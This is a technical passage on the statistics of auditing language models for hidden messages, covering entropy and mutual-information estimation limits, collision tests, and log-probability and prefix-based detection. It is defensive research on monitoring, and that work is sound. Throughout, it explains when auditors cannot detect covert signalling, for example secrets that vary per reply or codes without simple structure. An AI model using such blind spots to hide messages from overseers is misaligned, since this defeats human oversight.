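Low entropy limits how much information the outputs can hide, but an auditor relying on that limit needs an upper bound on the entropy, and the plug-in estimator tends to underestimate entropy. An auditor who treated the 13.3-bit estimate as an upper bound would certify that the 40-bit system can hide at most 13.3 bits, a third of its true capacity.

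A safer calculation uses coverage. It treats the outputs already seen in the usual way and assumes that the missing mass is spread evenly over all k possible outputs, which maximizes entropy. For the assistant with a 90% stock reply, a million samples leave a missing mass of about 10%. The unseen replies could then contribute up to 0.1 × 40 = 4 bits, and the uncertainty over whether the reply is the stock one adds 0.47. The upper bound is therefore 4.5 bits, which equals the true entropy in this case. The plug-in estimate was 2.1 bits. The bound is useful only when coverage is high or k is modest. With 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies, each 0.1% of missing mass could add 1.6 bits per reply.

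Even a correct ceiling on hidden bits is an average per reply, so the total a system can leak grows with the number of replies. The earlier system with one dominant reply and 1,000 rare ones averages only 0.18 bits per reply, yet a thousand of its replies could carry up to 180 bits, enough for a short password. Most of those bits come from the rare replies, which each carry about 10 bits beyond the signal that they are rare. An auditor who wants to limit what a system can leak in a month has to multiply the per-reply ceiling by the number of replies that month.

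High entropy is not a sign that anything is hidden. Varied wording is normal for a language model, and the honest 40-bit system has the highest entropy that 2⁴⁰ outputs allow. If the system signals a constant secret, its entropy falls by one bit. An auditor who knew the honest system's entropy could detect the drop, but doing so from text alone with a general-purpose entropy estimator takes on the order of 4 × 10¹⁰ replies. Access to log-probabilities would make it far easier. If the secret varies from reply to reply, the entropy does not fall, and even a perfect measurement of it would not reveal the signaling.

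## Theory: estimating divergence and mutual information

Entropy describes a single system, so an auditor cannot use it alone to determine whether varied wording is innocent. KL divergence compares the system with an honest one and determines how many samples a hypothesis test needs to tell them apart. Mutual information measures how much the outputs reveal about the secret. An auditor may need both, because a secret that varies from reply to reply can raise the mutual information while leaving the divergence at zero, the cryptographic definition of perfect hiding. Both quantities are at least as hard to estimate from samples as entropy.

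### Why KL divergence needs a limit on the ratio

Suppose an audited assistant opens half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", while the honest one almost always opens with "Certainly". If the honest assistant opens with "Sure" once in a million replies, the divergence is 9.0 bits. If it does so once in a trillion replies, the divergence is 18.9 bits. In either case, an auditor with 10,000 honest replies will see no "Sure" at least 99% of the time, so the auditor usually can't tell the two cases apart. As the honest assistant's probability of opening with "Sure" approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit, but the sample still almost always contains no "Sure".

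*Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) uses a pair of this kind to prove that the worst-case squared error is infinite for every estimator and every sample size, even with two possible outputs. The auditor can still put a lower bound on the divergence. If 10,000 honest replies include no "Sure", the honest probability of "Sure" is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, so the divergence is at least 4.9 bits. Raising this bound by one bit takes four times as many honest replies.

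Estimating the divergence becomes possible if the auditor can assume that the audited system gives no output more than u times as often as the honest one. The plug-in estimate still fails, because it is infinite whenever the audited sample contains an output that the honest sample lacks. Bu and colleagues therefore add a fraction of a count to every output's count in the honest sample. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2016) instead treats an output missing from n honest replies as if its frequency were 1/n. Both papers also use polynomial approximation, as for entropy, to construct an estimator with the best possible rate. The table gives the samples needed for a fixed accuracy, up to constant factors.

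| Estimator | Replies from the audited system | Replies from the honest system |
|---|---|---|
| Modified plug-in | k | k × u |
| Best possible | k/log k | k × u/log k |

The last row requires u to be at least about (log k)², which is 770 for k = 2⁴⁰. With u = 1,000, the modified plug-in estimator needs about 10¹² replies from the audited system and 10¹⁵ from the honest one, and the best estimator needs 4 × 10¹⁰ and 4 × 10¹³. Both need more replies from the honest system because the outputs that matter most are those it rarely gives.

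The estimator of Han and colleagues does not need k or u as inputs, but its guarantee depends on u being finite and small enough for the sample. An auditor cannot confirm this from samples. A system that reserves one reply for signalling, which the honest system never gives, violates the assumption however rarely it uses that reply. An auditor who cannot justify a limit on the ratio can instead estimate the squared Hellinger distance, which is half the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. This distance lies between 0 and 1, and about k/log k samples from each system are enough to estimate it without a limit on the ratio. In the example with "Sure", the squared distance is 0.292 when the honest system's probability of "Sure" is one in a million and 0.293 when it is one in a trillion.

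An auditor who knows the honest distribution needs no honest samples but may still need many replies from the audited system. If all 2⁴⁰ honest replies are equally likely, the divergence is 40 bits minus the audited system's entropy, so estimating it takes the same 4 × 10¹⁰ replies as estimating entropy. An auditor who can compute each reply's probability under both systems can instead average the log-ratios, which gives an unbiased estimate for any k. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise in that average by computing the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each step.

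### Mutual information from counts

On average, the plug-in estimate is too low for entropy but too high for mutual information. Suppose an auditor plants the result of a fresh coin toss before each of 10,000 replies from the 40-bit system, and records which replies followed heads and which followed tails. Almost certainly no reply repeats, so each recorded reply goes with only one side of the coin and seems to determine it. The plug-in estimate is therefore 1 bit, and it would be the same for an honest system, whose replies reveal nothing.

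Engineers who test whether a chip's physical behaviour, such as its power consumption, reveals its cryptographic key have the same problem. Masure, Cassiers and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators*, build on a proof that the plug-in estimate is on average never below the true value and falls towards it as measurements accumulate. They found that the bias grows exponentially with the number of readings in each measurement.

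Mutual information equals the entropy of the secret plus the entropy of the reply, minus their joint entropy. If secret and reply can each take k values, there are k² possible pairs. *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (2014) concludes that the plug-in estimator needs about k² samples and the best estimator about k²/log k. For a 40-bit secret and 2⁴⁰ replies, the lower figure is 4 × 10²² samples. A one-bit secret needs far fewer because there are only twice as many pairs as replies.

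### The limit on certified information

These rates assume a known limit on k. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved a limit on what an auditor can guarantee without that assumption. The auditor has N independent pairs, each consisting of a secret and the reply that followed it, and uses a method that computes a lower bound on the mutual information. The bound must be correct with a probability of at least 99% for every possible distribution of pairs. If N is at least 50, any such method returns at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96%, however large the true mutual information is.

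To certify 40 hidden bits, which is 27.7 nats, the auditor therefore needs at least about 86,000 pairs. For 100 bits the minimum is about 9 × 10¹³, which would take 2,900 years to collect at a thousand replies a second. Every two additional bits double the requirement. A real method may need more than these minimums.

The theorem sets no sample requirement for certifying a single hidden bit, because its ceiling is already 18 bits at N = 50. If an auditor cannot find one bit, the cause is something else, such as not knowing the code. The limit applies to the information in one reply, so it matters how a sender spreads a message. No practical sample can certify 100 bits hidden in one reply, but an auditor may still be able to certify them if the sender hides one bit in each of 100 replies.

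The paper's proof for KL divergence shows most clearly why such limits exist. It assumes that the auditor knows the audited system's probabilities exactly and has N replies from the honest system. The proof compares the honest system with an altered one that draws, on average, one in N replies from the audited system's distribution.

1. The altered system gives every reply at least 1/N of its probability under the audited system. The audited system's divergence from it is therefore at most ln N nats.
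2. For N of at least 2, there is at least a one-in-four chance that a sample of N replies from the altered system contains none of the rare draws. Such a sample has the same distribution as one from the honest system.
3. A method with an error probability of 1% may report more than ln N for the altered system at most 1% of the time. It can then report more than ln N for the honest system at most 4% of the time, because otherwise the samples without a rare draw would produce too many errors on the altered system.

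With 10,000 honest replies, the auditor can certify at most 9.2 nats, or 13.3 bits. This limit holds even if the audited system writes only things that an honest one never would, which makes the true divergence infinite. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) restates the limit for an auditor who has only samples from both systems.

The bound on mutual information uses a related argument about entropy. A reply cannot reveal more bits about a secret than the secret contains, so anyone who certifies 40 bits of mutual information also certifies at least 40 bits of entropy. Suppose 10,000 replies each state the secret openly, and all the secrets differ. The secrets might still come from a list of only 10 billion, since 10,000 random draws from such a list contain a repeat only 0.5% of the time. Each secret would then contain 33.2 bits.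 The theorem's ceiling for 10,000 pairs is 33.8 bits.

The proof turns this into a construction that works for any distribution. McAllester and Stratos rank the outputs by probability and leave the first cN² unchanged, where c is a constant. They spread the remaining probability evenly over the next cN² outputs and delete the rest. The altered distribution has at most 2cN² outputs, so its entropy is at most 2 ln N + ln 2c. Each output outside the unchanged group has probability at most 1/(cN²), both before and after the change. A sample of N outputs contains about N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any of these rare outputs appears twice is at most about 1/(2c). Without such a repeat, the two distributions produce the same patterns of repeats, and the auditor cannot tell that outputs were deleted. Setting c to 34 is enough for the stated probabilities, and ln 2c is then 4.2, which the theorem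 rounds up to 5.

### Upper bounds from a scoring model

Upper bounds on entropy are much easier to obtain. An auditor can take any model that assigns probabilities to replies and average the surprise, log₂(1/q), over a sample of replies, where q is the probability the model gives each one. As the sample grows, this average converges to the cross-entropy, which equals the true entropy if the model's probabilities are exactly right and exceeds it otherwise, so a poor model gives a looser bound that is still valid.

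If no reply can score more than F bits, the average score of N replies is within F√(ln(2/δ)/2N) of the cross-entropy with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose replies have at most 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the auditor mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the model's prediction at each step. No token can then score more than 22.3 bits, so F is about 2,225. If 10,000 replies average 150 bits, their entropy is at most 186 bits with 99% confidence. With a million replies, the margin shrinks from 36 bits to 3.6. The auditor must fix the scoring model before seeing the replies, but needs no limit on k.

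This bound also limits hidden information, but it includes all innocent variation in wording and may be far above the true entropy. For the 40-bit system, a model that assigns every version equal probability gives a bound of 40 bits whether or not the system signals a constant secret. A receiver who knows which half of the versions is in use can predict the replies with one bit less surprise.

To prove a lower bound on entropy, an auditor would have to show that no model could predict the replies better than the bound allows. McAllester and Stratos compare this to proving that superintelligence does not exist. For example, a system might compute apparently random wording from a short key. Anyone with the key could predict every word, but an auditor without it would still measure high entropy, even with their best model.

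### Secrets planted by the auditor

The limit of 2 ln N + 5 nats applies only to methods that must work for every distribution, including every distribution of the secret. An auditor who plants the secrets knows their distribution, and so can obtain large lower bounds with a practical number of samples. The mutual information is the secret's entropy minus the uncertainty about the secret that remains after seeing the reply. The auditor knows the first term exactly and can bound the second from above with the cross-entropy of a decoder, which is any model that predicts the secret from the reply. Subtracting this upper bound from the entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

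Suppose the auditor plants random 40-bit secrets and trains a decoder that gives its best guess a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% over the remaining possibilities. If the guess is right on 900 of 1,000 fresh pairs, the average surprise is 4.5 bits, with a margin of 2.2 bits at 99% confidence, so the replies reveal at least 33 bits about the secret. If the auditor didn't know how the secrets were generated, they could certify at most 27 bits from 1,000 pairs, even if every guess were right.

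This approach depends on finding a decoder that works. Masure and colleagues proved that for small neural networks and logistic regression, the gap between a trained decoder and the best possible one of its type shrinks at least as fast as about 1/√N. They also give the evaluator a way to decide when to stop collecting samples. A decoder fitted as well as possible scores better than this best possible level on its training data and worse on fresh data. Once the two scores nearly agree, more samples will not improve this type of decoder much, although a different type might still extract more information.

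### The difference of two upper bounds

Often the auditor does not control the secret. It might be the contents of users' private files, whose entropy nobody knows. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating the mutual information as the difference between the cross-entropies of two scoring models, one that predicts the reply without the secret and one that predicts it given the secret.

Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on an entropy, but their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. Suppose replies have 100 bits of entropy, or 90 once the secret is known, so the mutual information is 10 bits. If the model without the secret overshoots by 5 bits and the model with it by 1, the estimate is 14 bits; if the overshoots are swapped, it is 6. The method is useful when the two models have similar weaknesses, because their errors then largely cancel.

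McAllester and Stratos tested the method on real text and estimated that related news articles share 120 bits of information, and English sentences and their German translations share 55. As a check, they shuffled the pairs, which should bring the estimates to about zero, and got −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Mutual information cannot be negative, so these figures roughly indicate the method's error. An error of two bits is small compared with 120 bits, but an auditor looking for one hidden bit per reply could not rely on this estimate.

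The scoring models are now far better, but the estimate still has no guarantee. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, used four open-weight language models to measure how much a passage of a book or scientific document reveals about the next one. They scored the second passage with and without the first, and state that the difference need not equal or bound the true mutual information. They also estimated a separate quantity, which is a true lower bound when averaged over all text, at up to 1,282 bits for 64-kilobyte passages. They describe these figures as estimates from a finite sample, not certified bounds. Certifying 1,282 bits without assumptions would take roughly 10¹⁹² pairs. The same caution applies to mutual information measured on models' reasoning traces.

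### Neural estimators

Neural estimators train a network, called a critic, to give high scores to genuine pairs of secret and reply and low scores to shuffled ones. The best known is MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation, 2018). It takes the average score on genuine pairs and subtracts the logarithm of the average exponentiated score on shuffled pairs. With exact averages, the result is a valid lower bound on mutual information. But a few very rare shuffled pairs can dominate the exponential average, and the auditor's sample will probably not include them. MINE included a proof that a moderate number of samples is enough, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in it, and the corrected number is exponential.

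Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed that even a perfect critic does not solve this problem. With n shuffled pairs and a true mutual information of b bits, the variance of the estimate is at least about (2ᵇ − 1)/n in squared nats for large n. Reducing the typical error to one nat takes about a thousand shuffled pairs when the true value is 10 bits, and about a trillion when it is 40. Contrastive estimators, whose critic picks the genuine partner out of n candidates, are more stable, but their estimates can never exceed log n.

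McAllester and Stratos compared several methods on artificial data with known mutual information, training each for 3,000 steps on fresh batches of 128 pairs. All values in the table are in nats.

| True value | Difference of entropies | MINE | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 4.19 | 2.57 | 2.73 |
| 18.41 | 18.38 | 9.38 | 4.82 |
| 106.29 | 104.18 | 34.56 | 4.85 |

The contrastive estimator's estimates rose no higher than ln 128, or 4.85 nats. The difference of entropies stayed close to the true value throughout, but the setting was favourable. The method's scoring models suited the data, and McAllester and Stratos tuned every method using the true value, which an auditor does not have.

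Song and Ermon also tested whether estimators obey basic rules, such as that independent variables share no information and that two independent copies of a pair share twice as much as one. None of the estimators passed all the tests on images. Those that model the probabilities themselves, as the difference of entropies does, performed poorly when the true information was low, so an auditor using them to look for a small leak would risk false alarms. Critic-based estimators performed poorly when the true information was high, and would give unreliable figures for a large leak. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (Brekelmans, Huang and Ghassemi, 2023) avoids the need for exponentially many samples by assuming that some of the underlying probabilities are known. Its methods estimated large values closely in experiments where the full joint distribution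 was known.

Neural estimates from samples alone can be accurate if the dependence has a simple structure. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) obtained reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples of artificial data with 500 dimensions, because a few underlying variables carried all the shared information. A code designed to avoid detection may have no such structure. They also note that there is no accepted test for whether a neural estimator has failed, and propose repeating the estimate on subsets of the data and checking whether it drifts with sample size.

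A critic can provide evidence that replies depend on the secret even when its estimate of the amount is unreliable. If it scores genuine pairs higher than shuffled ones on data it was not trained on, by more than chance would explain, then the replies reveal something about the secret. In one case in *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* (2026), MINE gave 0.95 and a nearest-neighbour method gave 0.10, so the paper uses its estimates only to rank cases and separate real pairs from shuffled ones, not to certify an amount. A negative result is much weaker evidence. If the 40-bit system splits its replies without a simple rule, a critic trained on 10,000 planted pairs will do no better than chance on fresh ones, although each reply fully determines its secret bit.

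## Theory: testing for a difference, and what extra access saves

An auditor often needs to know only whether a system differs from an honest one. Testing for a difference takes far fewer samples than estimating the entropy or the divergence. A test only has to separate the reference distribution from those at least a stated distance away, while an estimator has to return different values for any two distributions whose entropies differ, even if they produce almost the same pattern of repeats. In the 40-bit example, a general-purpose estimator needs on the order of 4 × 10¹⁰ replies to detect the missing bit of entropy. Testing for the same constant secret takes between ten and a few million replies, depending on what the auditor knows about the code.

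### When the auditor knows both distributions

If the auditor knows how probable each reply is under the honest system and under the suspected dishonest one, the best procedure is the likelihood-ratio test. For each reply, the auditor divides its probability under the dishonest system by its probability under the honest one and takes the logarithm of the result. The auditor then adds up these values and flags the system if the total passes a threshold. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a lower miss rate.

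If the honest assistant opens with "Sure" half the time and the biased one does so three quarters of the time, each "Sure" adds 0.58 bits to the total and each "Certainly" subtracts 1 bit. On average, the total rises by 0.19 bits per reply if the assistant is biased and falls by 0.21 bits if it is honest. These amounts are the two KL divergences between the assistants.

If the auditor accepts a fixed miss rate, the false-alarm rate halves roughly every 1/D replies, where D is the KL divergence of the dishonest system from the honest one in bits. Reaching a false-alarm rate of α therefore takes on the order of log₂(1/α)/D replies. If both error rates have to fall together, a smaller quantity called the Chernoff information replaces D. The Chernoff information for the two assistants is 0.05 bits, which suggests about 130 replies for error rates of 1%, but an exact calculation shows that about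 80 are enough.

In the 40-bit example with a known code, D is 1 bit. An auditor who suspects that the system is signalling 1 can check whether every reply comes from the second half of the versions. If the system is signalling 1, every reply does, so the test never misses it. Ten honest replies all come from that half with a probability of 1 in 1,024, which is the false-alarm rate for ten samples. An auditor who would also flag a system signalling 0 needs an eleventh reply for the same rate.

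### A list of candidate codes

An auditor who doesn't know the code may still be able to list possible ones. Suppose the list has a million candidates, each with its own half from which all replies would come. The auditor flags the system if any candidate fits every reply. For one candidate, n honest replies all fit by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that at least one of the million fits is at most the sum of the individual chances, 10⁶ × 2⁻ⁿ, however much the candidates overlap (the union bound). This is at most 1% when 2ⁿ is at least 10⁸, so 27 replies suffice for a 1% false-alarm rate.

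Making the list a thousand times longer requires only ten more replies, so the list can cover a whole family of codes. The parity code (an even or odd number of second-choice wordings) uses all forty places, but a sender could use any subset of them. That gives about 2⁴⁰ parity codes, or 2⁴¹ candidates if the secret can be 0 or 1. By the same calculation, 48 replies are enough to test all of them with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The auditor can find a parity rule that fits every reply by solving a system of linear equations instead of trying the codes one at a time.

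This efficiency depends on the true code being on the list, and the auditor must fix the list before seeing the replies. The method also fails if the list includes every possible split of the versions. The union bound then requires about 1.1 trillion replies, and 10,000 would not be enough because any 10,000 replies fit some split perfectly.

### Counting repeats when the code is unknown

An auditor who cannot list the codes can still test the replies against the known honest distribution. If the system signals a constant secret, it uses only half the versions, so two replies match with probability 2/k instead of 1/k. The collision test checks for this increase by counting matching pairs.

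With about 5.2 million replies, or five times the square root of k, the auditor should expect 12.5 repeats from the honest system and 25 from the dishonest one. Flagging any system with 19 or more repeats gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% and a miss rate of about 9%. Just over 8 million replies bring both rates down to about 1%. At a thousand replies a second, the smaller sample takes an hour and a half to collect, compared with 15 months for the best entropy estimator.

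No test can do much better from text alone. Canonne, Ron and Servedio (2015), in *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples*, give a short proof using the same kind of system, which chooses evenly among a randomly selected half of the outputs. As long as no reply repeats, its samples have exactly the same distribution as an honest system's. With many fewer than √k samples, repeats are rare for both systems, so the auditor can't reliably tell them apart.

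Smaller differences take more samples to detect. If the honest system gives k equally likely outputs and the audited one is at total variation distance ε from it, the chance of a match rises from 1/k to at least (1 + 4ε²)/k. When ε = 0.5, this gives the doubling in the example. The auditor needs on the order of √k/ε² samples to distinguish the rise from chance. A system that uses the code in one reply out of ten has an ε of 0.05, so its match rate increases by only 1% and the auditor needs roughly 500 million replies. An auditor who knew the code could detect the same system with about 2,200 replies.

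The rate √k/ε² also covers non-uniform references, but it overestimates the samples needed for many of them. One example is the earlier system that gives one stock reply 99% of the time and spreads the rest over 1,000 others. Any system at distance 0.05 from it gives the stock reply at most 95% of the time, because the rare replies together account for only 1%. The auditor can therefore count only the stock replies, and 200 samples keep both error rates below 10%.

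A collision test can also work without a reference distribution if the auditor planted the secrets. Suppose a fresh coin toss sets the secret bit before each reply, and the auditor sorts the replies into two piles by the toss. A repeated reply from an honest system is as likely to fall across the piles as within one, while a system that signals the bit never gives the same reply in both piles. The auditor flags the system if there are at least seven repeats and none falls across the piles, which would happen less than 1% of the time with an honest system. With 5.2 million replies, this rule catches the dishonest system about 96% of the time. An auditor could similarly test whether two agents act independently by comparing real pairs of their outputs with shuffled pairs.

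### When the reference is only a sample

A developer may be unable to list the honest probabilities but able to run an honest copy of the system. The auditor then has two samples and asks whether they come from the same distribution, which statisticians call closeness testing. (Comparing one sample with a known distribution is identity testing.)

One way to compare the samples is to count how often each output appears in them. An output that appears X times in one sample and Y times in the other adds (X − Y)² − X − Y to a total. An output seen only once adds zero, one seen twice in the same sample adds 2, and one seen once in each sample subtracts 2. If the two systems are identical, the total is zero on average, so a positive total suggests a difference.

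Common outputs repeat so often that their random fluctuations can hide the evidence from rare ones. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, therefore divide each output's contribution by a scaling factor estimated from a separate part of the sample. The auditor still has to learn from data which outputs are common, which raises the worst-case sample requirement to the larger of √k/ε² and k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3). With k = 2⁴⁰ possible outputs, k^(2/3) is about 100 million, while √k is about 1 million.

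The higher rate applies to difficult mixes of common and rare outputs. In the 40-bit example no honest reply is common, so comparing the two collision counts would still work with several million replies from each system. Testing against a sampled reference also takes no more samples than testing against a known one, up to constants, when the difference ε is below k^(−1/4), about one in a thousand here, because √k/ε² is then the larger of the two terms.

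### Tolerating innocent differences

The analysis so far assumes that the honest system matches the reference exactly. Real systems seldom do, because a software update or hardware change can shift the probabilities slightly. A collision test is very sensitive to some of these shifts. Suppose a harmless quirk makes an otherwise honest 40-bit system give one particular version once in 100,000 replies. The total variation distance from the reference is only 0.00001, but in 5.2 million replies that version appears about 52 times, which produces almost 1,400 matching pairs instead of the 12.5 the auditor expected.

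The auditor could notice this one reply and set it aside, but a quirk spread more widely is harder to recognise. If 1% of replies come from a favoured group of about 110 million versions, the total variation distance is 0.01 and the chance of a match doubles to 2/k. A constant secret at a distance of 0.5 gives the same chance, so counting pairs cannot tell the two apart. Counting triples would separate them after about 90 million replies, but other innocent changes can match the signalling system in triples too. As with entropy, allowing for all such cases raises the number of replies needed towards k/log k.

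A tolerant test has to accept any system within distance ε₁ of the reference and reject any system beyond ε₂. Canonne, Jain and colleagues worked out how its cost grows between the two extremes. The price of tolerance depends on ρ = ε₁/ε₂², and the number of samples is about

√k/ε₂² + k × max(ρ, ρ²),

with an uncertainty of one factor of log k in the second term. When ε₁ is a fixed fraction of a constant ε₂, the known optimum is k/log k. For the 40-bit system with ε₂ = 0.5, tolerating innocent differences of 1% raises the requirement from a few million replies to at least about a billion, with constants set to one. An auditor who can afford only the original few million can tolerate an innocent difference of about one in a million. Their test does not need ε₁ as an input, so the auditor gets whatever tolerance the sample size allows.

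These rates are hard to apply to text, which has no fixed k. Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2025), in *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*, choose a maximum length that the reference distribution rarely exceeds, discard longer strings, and run a tolerant test on the rest. The test accepts a system whose distance from the reference is below a chosen limit and rejects one beyond five thirds of that limit. It needs about √k/ε² + k/log k samples, where k is now the number of possible strings up to the maximum length.

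Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose this kind of test for language models in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* but have not run it on a real one. The obstacle is that k, the number of possible outputs, grows exponentially with output length. For an agent that issues up to nine commands from a menu of four, k is about 350,000, and the test would need on the order of 100,000 logs for ε = 0.1. For replies of up to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, even √k is about 10²³⁵.

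### The dispute over detecting AI-written text

The debate over whether AI-written text can be reliably detected involves the same quantities. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses the total variation distance δ between human and machine text to limit how well any detector can perform. It measures performance by the probability that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. This probability cannot exceed 0.5 + δ − δ²/2. If δ is 0.1, the limit is 0.595, and it falls towards 0.5 as models write more like people.

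The bound concerns a single text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has many, such as all the posts from one social media account. If δ isn't zero, the distance between the human and machine distributions of n independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, so on the order of 1/δ² texts are enough. For instance, if a feature appears in 45% of human posts and 55% of machine posts, δ is 0.1 for a detector that looks only at that feature. About 540 posts bring both error rates down to 1%.

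Both results are correct. Schnell (2026) observes in *Who Wrote This?* that one describes what happens as the two distributions move closer together, and the other describes how more evidence helps detect the gap that remains. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* that, under certain assumptions, rewriting can narrow this gap by bringing machine text closer to a human distribution. If δ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the number of texts needed rises from the order of 100 to the order of 10,000, because it scales as 1/δ². No number is enough when δ is zero, as it is for a system whose secret varies at random while its overall distribution matches an honest one.

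Extra texts help the detector only to the extent that they are independent. An account that posts the same text a hundred times has supplied only one sample. If posts come in batches of ten near-copies, the detector needs about ten times as many posts to reach the same error rates.

A known reference matters just as much, and for human writing there isn't one. Schnell points out that a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft are not drawing from the same distribution. A detector that ignores this can flag human writing as AI-generated. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell recounts, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. The average false-alarm rate was 61.3%, and it fell to 11.6% after ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary. Another group built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination,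 a standardised test. It reported near-perfect separation of human and AI-generated essays and found no evidence of a disadvantage for non-native speakers.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, calculates how an unknown reference limits detection when a university has one essay per student. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written essays, and 10% of students have writing within a distance of 0.05 of AI text. The detector must flag each of those students' honest essays at least 75% of the time, because its flag rates on two distributions cannot differ by more than the distance between them. Across all students, at least 7.5% of honest essays are therefore falsely flagged. If the university instead caps the false-alarm rate at 1% for every student, and the student whose writing is closest to AI text is at distance 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of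 AI-written essays.

Changing the evidence can remove this limit, but improving the detector cannot. Garland suggests building a profile of each student's writing from several submissions, which would replace the unknown reference with a sampled one. An auditor of a known model is in a better position, since the developer may be able to supply a reference for the exact prompt. The auditor can also request independent replies and isn't limited to reading finished text.

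### What log-probabilities save

If the system reports the probability of each reply, the auditor doesn't have to estimate it from how often replies repeat. Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, studied testers that can both draw samples and look up the probability of any output. Log-probability access to a language model allows both. The table compares this access with plain sampling and with conditional sampling, in which the tester chooses a subset of outputs and receives a sample from it. The rates omit constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

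| Question | Samples only | With log-probabilities | With conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system match a known reference? | √k/ε² | 1/ε | 1/ε⁴ |
| Do two sampled systems match? | Larger of √k/ε² and k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) | 1/ε | (log k)⁵/ε⁴ |
| Is the system within ε₁ of the reference or beyond ε₂? | k/log k for constant ε₁ and ε₂ | 1/(ε₂ − ε₁)² | 1/(ε₂ − ε₁)²⁰ for a uniform reference |

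Entropy is the average surprise of a reply, so the auditor can estimate it by reading off the surprise of each sampled reply and taking the mean. Extremely improbable replies could make the mean unstable, but together they contribute almost nothing to the entropy, so the auditor can ignore those below a probability cut-off. The remaining values are at most of the order of log k, so the auditor needs about (log(k/Δ))²/Δ² samples to come within Δ of the true entropy. For a fixed accuracy and k = 2⁴⁰, this is on the order of (log k)², or about 770 replies, compared with 4 × 10¹⁰ when the auditor sees only the text.

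Comparing two systems is even simpler. If they are at distance ε, the audited system gives at least a fraction ε of its replies with higher probability than the honest system would. The auditor looks up each reply's probability under both systems until the two probabilities differ. For ε = 0.01, 300 replies are enough to find a difference at least 95% of the time. In the 40-bit example, when the system signals a constant secret, every version it uses has a probability of 2⁻³⁹ instead of 2⁻⁴⁰, so a single reply is enough.

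An exact comparison would also flag harmless numerical differences. With log-probabilities, an auditor can tolerate small differences and still need few replies. For each reply from the audited system, let p be its probability under that system and q its probability under the reference. The average of 1 − q/p, counted as zero when q exceeds p, equals the total variation distance. About 1,060 replies are enough to estimate this distance to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, whatever k is. Canonne and Rubinfeld show that the method still works if the reported probabilities are off by a small factor.

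An auditor who can see log-probabilities must still wait for rare replies to appear. Canonne and Rubinfeld show this with a pair of systems. With k = 2⁴⁰, each gives the same stock reply 97.5% of the time. One spreads the remaining 2.5% over 40 other replies and the other over about 41,000, so their entropies differ by a quarter of a bit. Once the auditor sees one of these other replies, its probability identifies the system, since it is 1 in 1,600 for one and 1 in 1.6 million for the other. But the auditor has to wait about 40 replies to see one. Similarly, an auditor will usually need hundreds of thousands of replies to find a signal that a system uses once in a million, unless they already suspect which reply to look up.

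### What chosen prefixes save

Conditional sampling lets the auditor request samples where they are most informative. In the simplest version, the auditor names two outputs and the system returns one of them in proportion to their probabilities. Canonne, Ron and Servedio proved that about 1/ε² such requests are enough to tell whether a distribution is uniform, regardless of k. For other questions, their guarantees grow only as a power of log k, but the powers are high. Comparing two sampled systems takes (log k)⁵ requests, which is no fewer than the samples needed without conditioning when k is 2⁴⁰. Estimating the distance from uniform to within 0.1 would take 10²⁰ requests by their formula. For these questions, conditional sampling reduces the number needed when k is far larger, as it is for ordinary replies.

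An auditor who wants to know which of two replies a language model would have written can fix the first words of a reply and sample the continuation. This is a better way to find out than asking the model, because the question is a new prompt with its own distribution. In the 40-bit example, the auditor can take one of the system's replies, keep the first 39 wordings and have the system choose the last one again ten times. An honest system repeats the original choice all ten times with a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the system signals a constant secret through the parity of all forty wordings, the first 39 determine the last, so it always repeats the original choice.

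If the split follows no simple rule, only about half of the prefixes force the final choice. The auditor can repeat the procedure with ten different replies and flag the system if any of them yields the original wording all ten times. The false-alarm rate is at most 1% and the miss rate about 0.1%. The test takes ten replies and 100 short continuations, while the collision test needed 5.2 million replies with the same knowledge of the code.

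The auditor has to test more than the last place, because a code that depends only on earlier wordings would pass a test there. The total KL divergence between two systems is the sum of the average divergences between their next choices at each place in the reply. If signalling creates a total divergence of 1 bit over forty places, at least one place must have an average divergence of at least a fortieth of a bit. This is why the amount of testing needed can grow with the length of a reply instead of the number of possible replies, which is exponential in the length.

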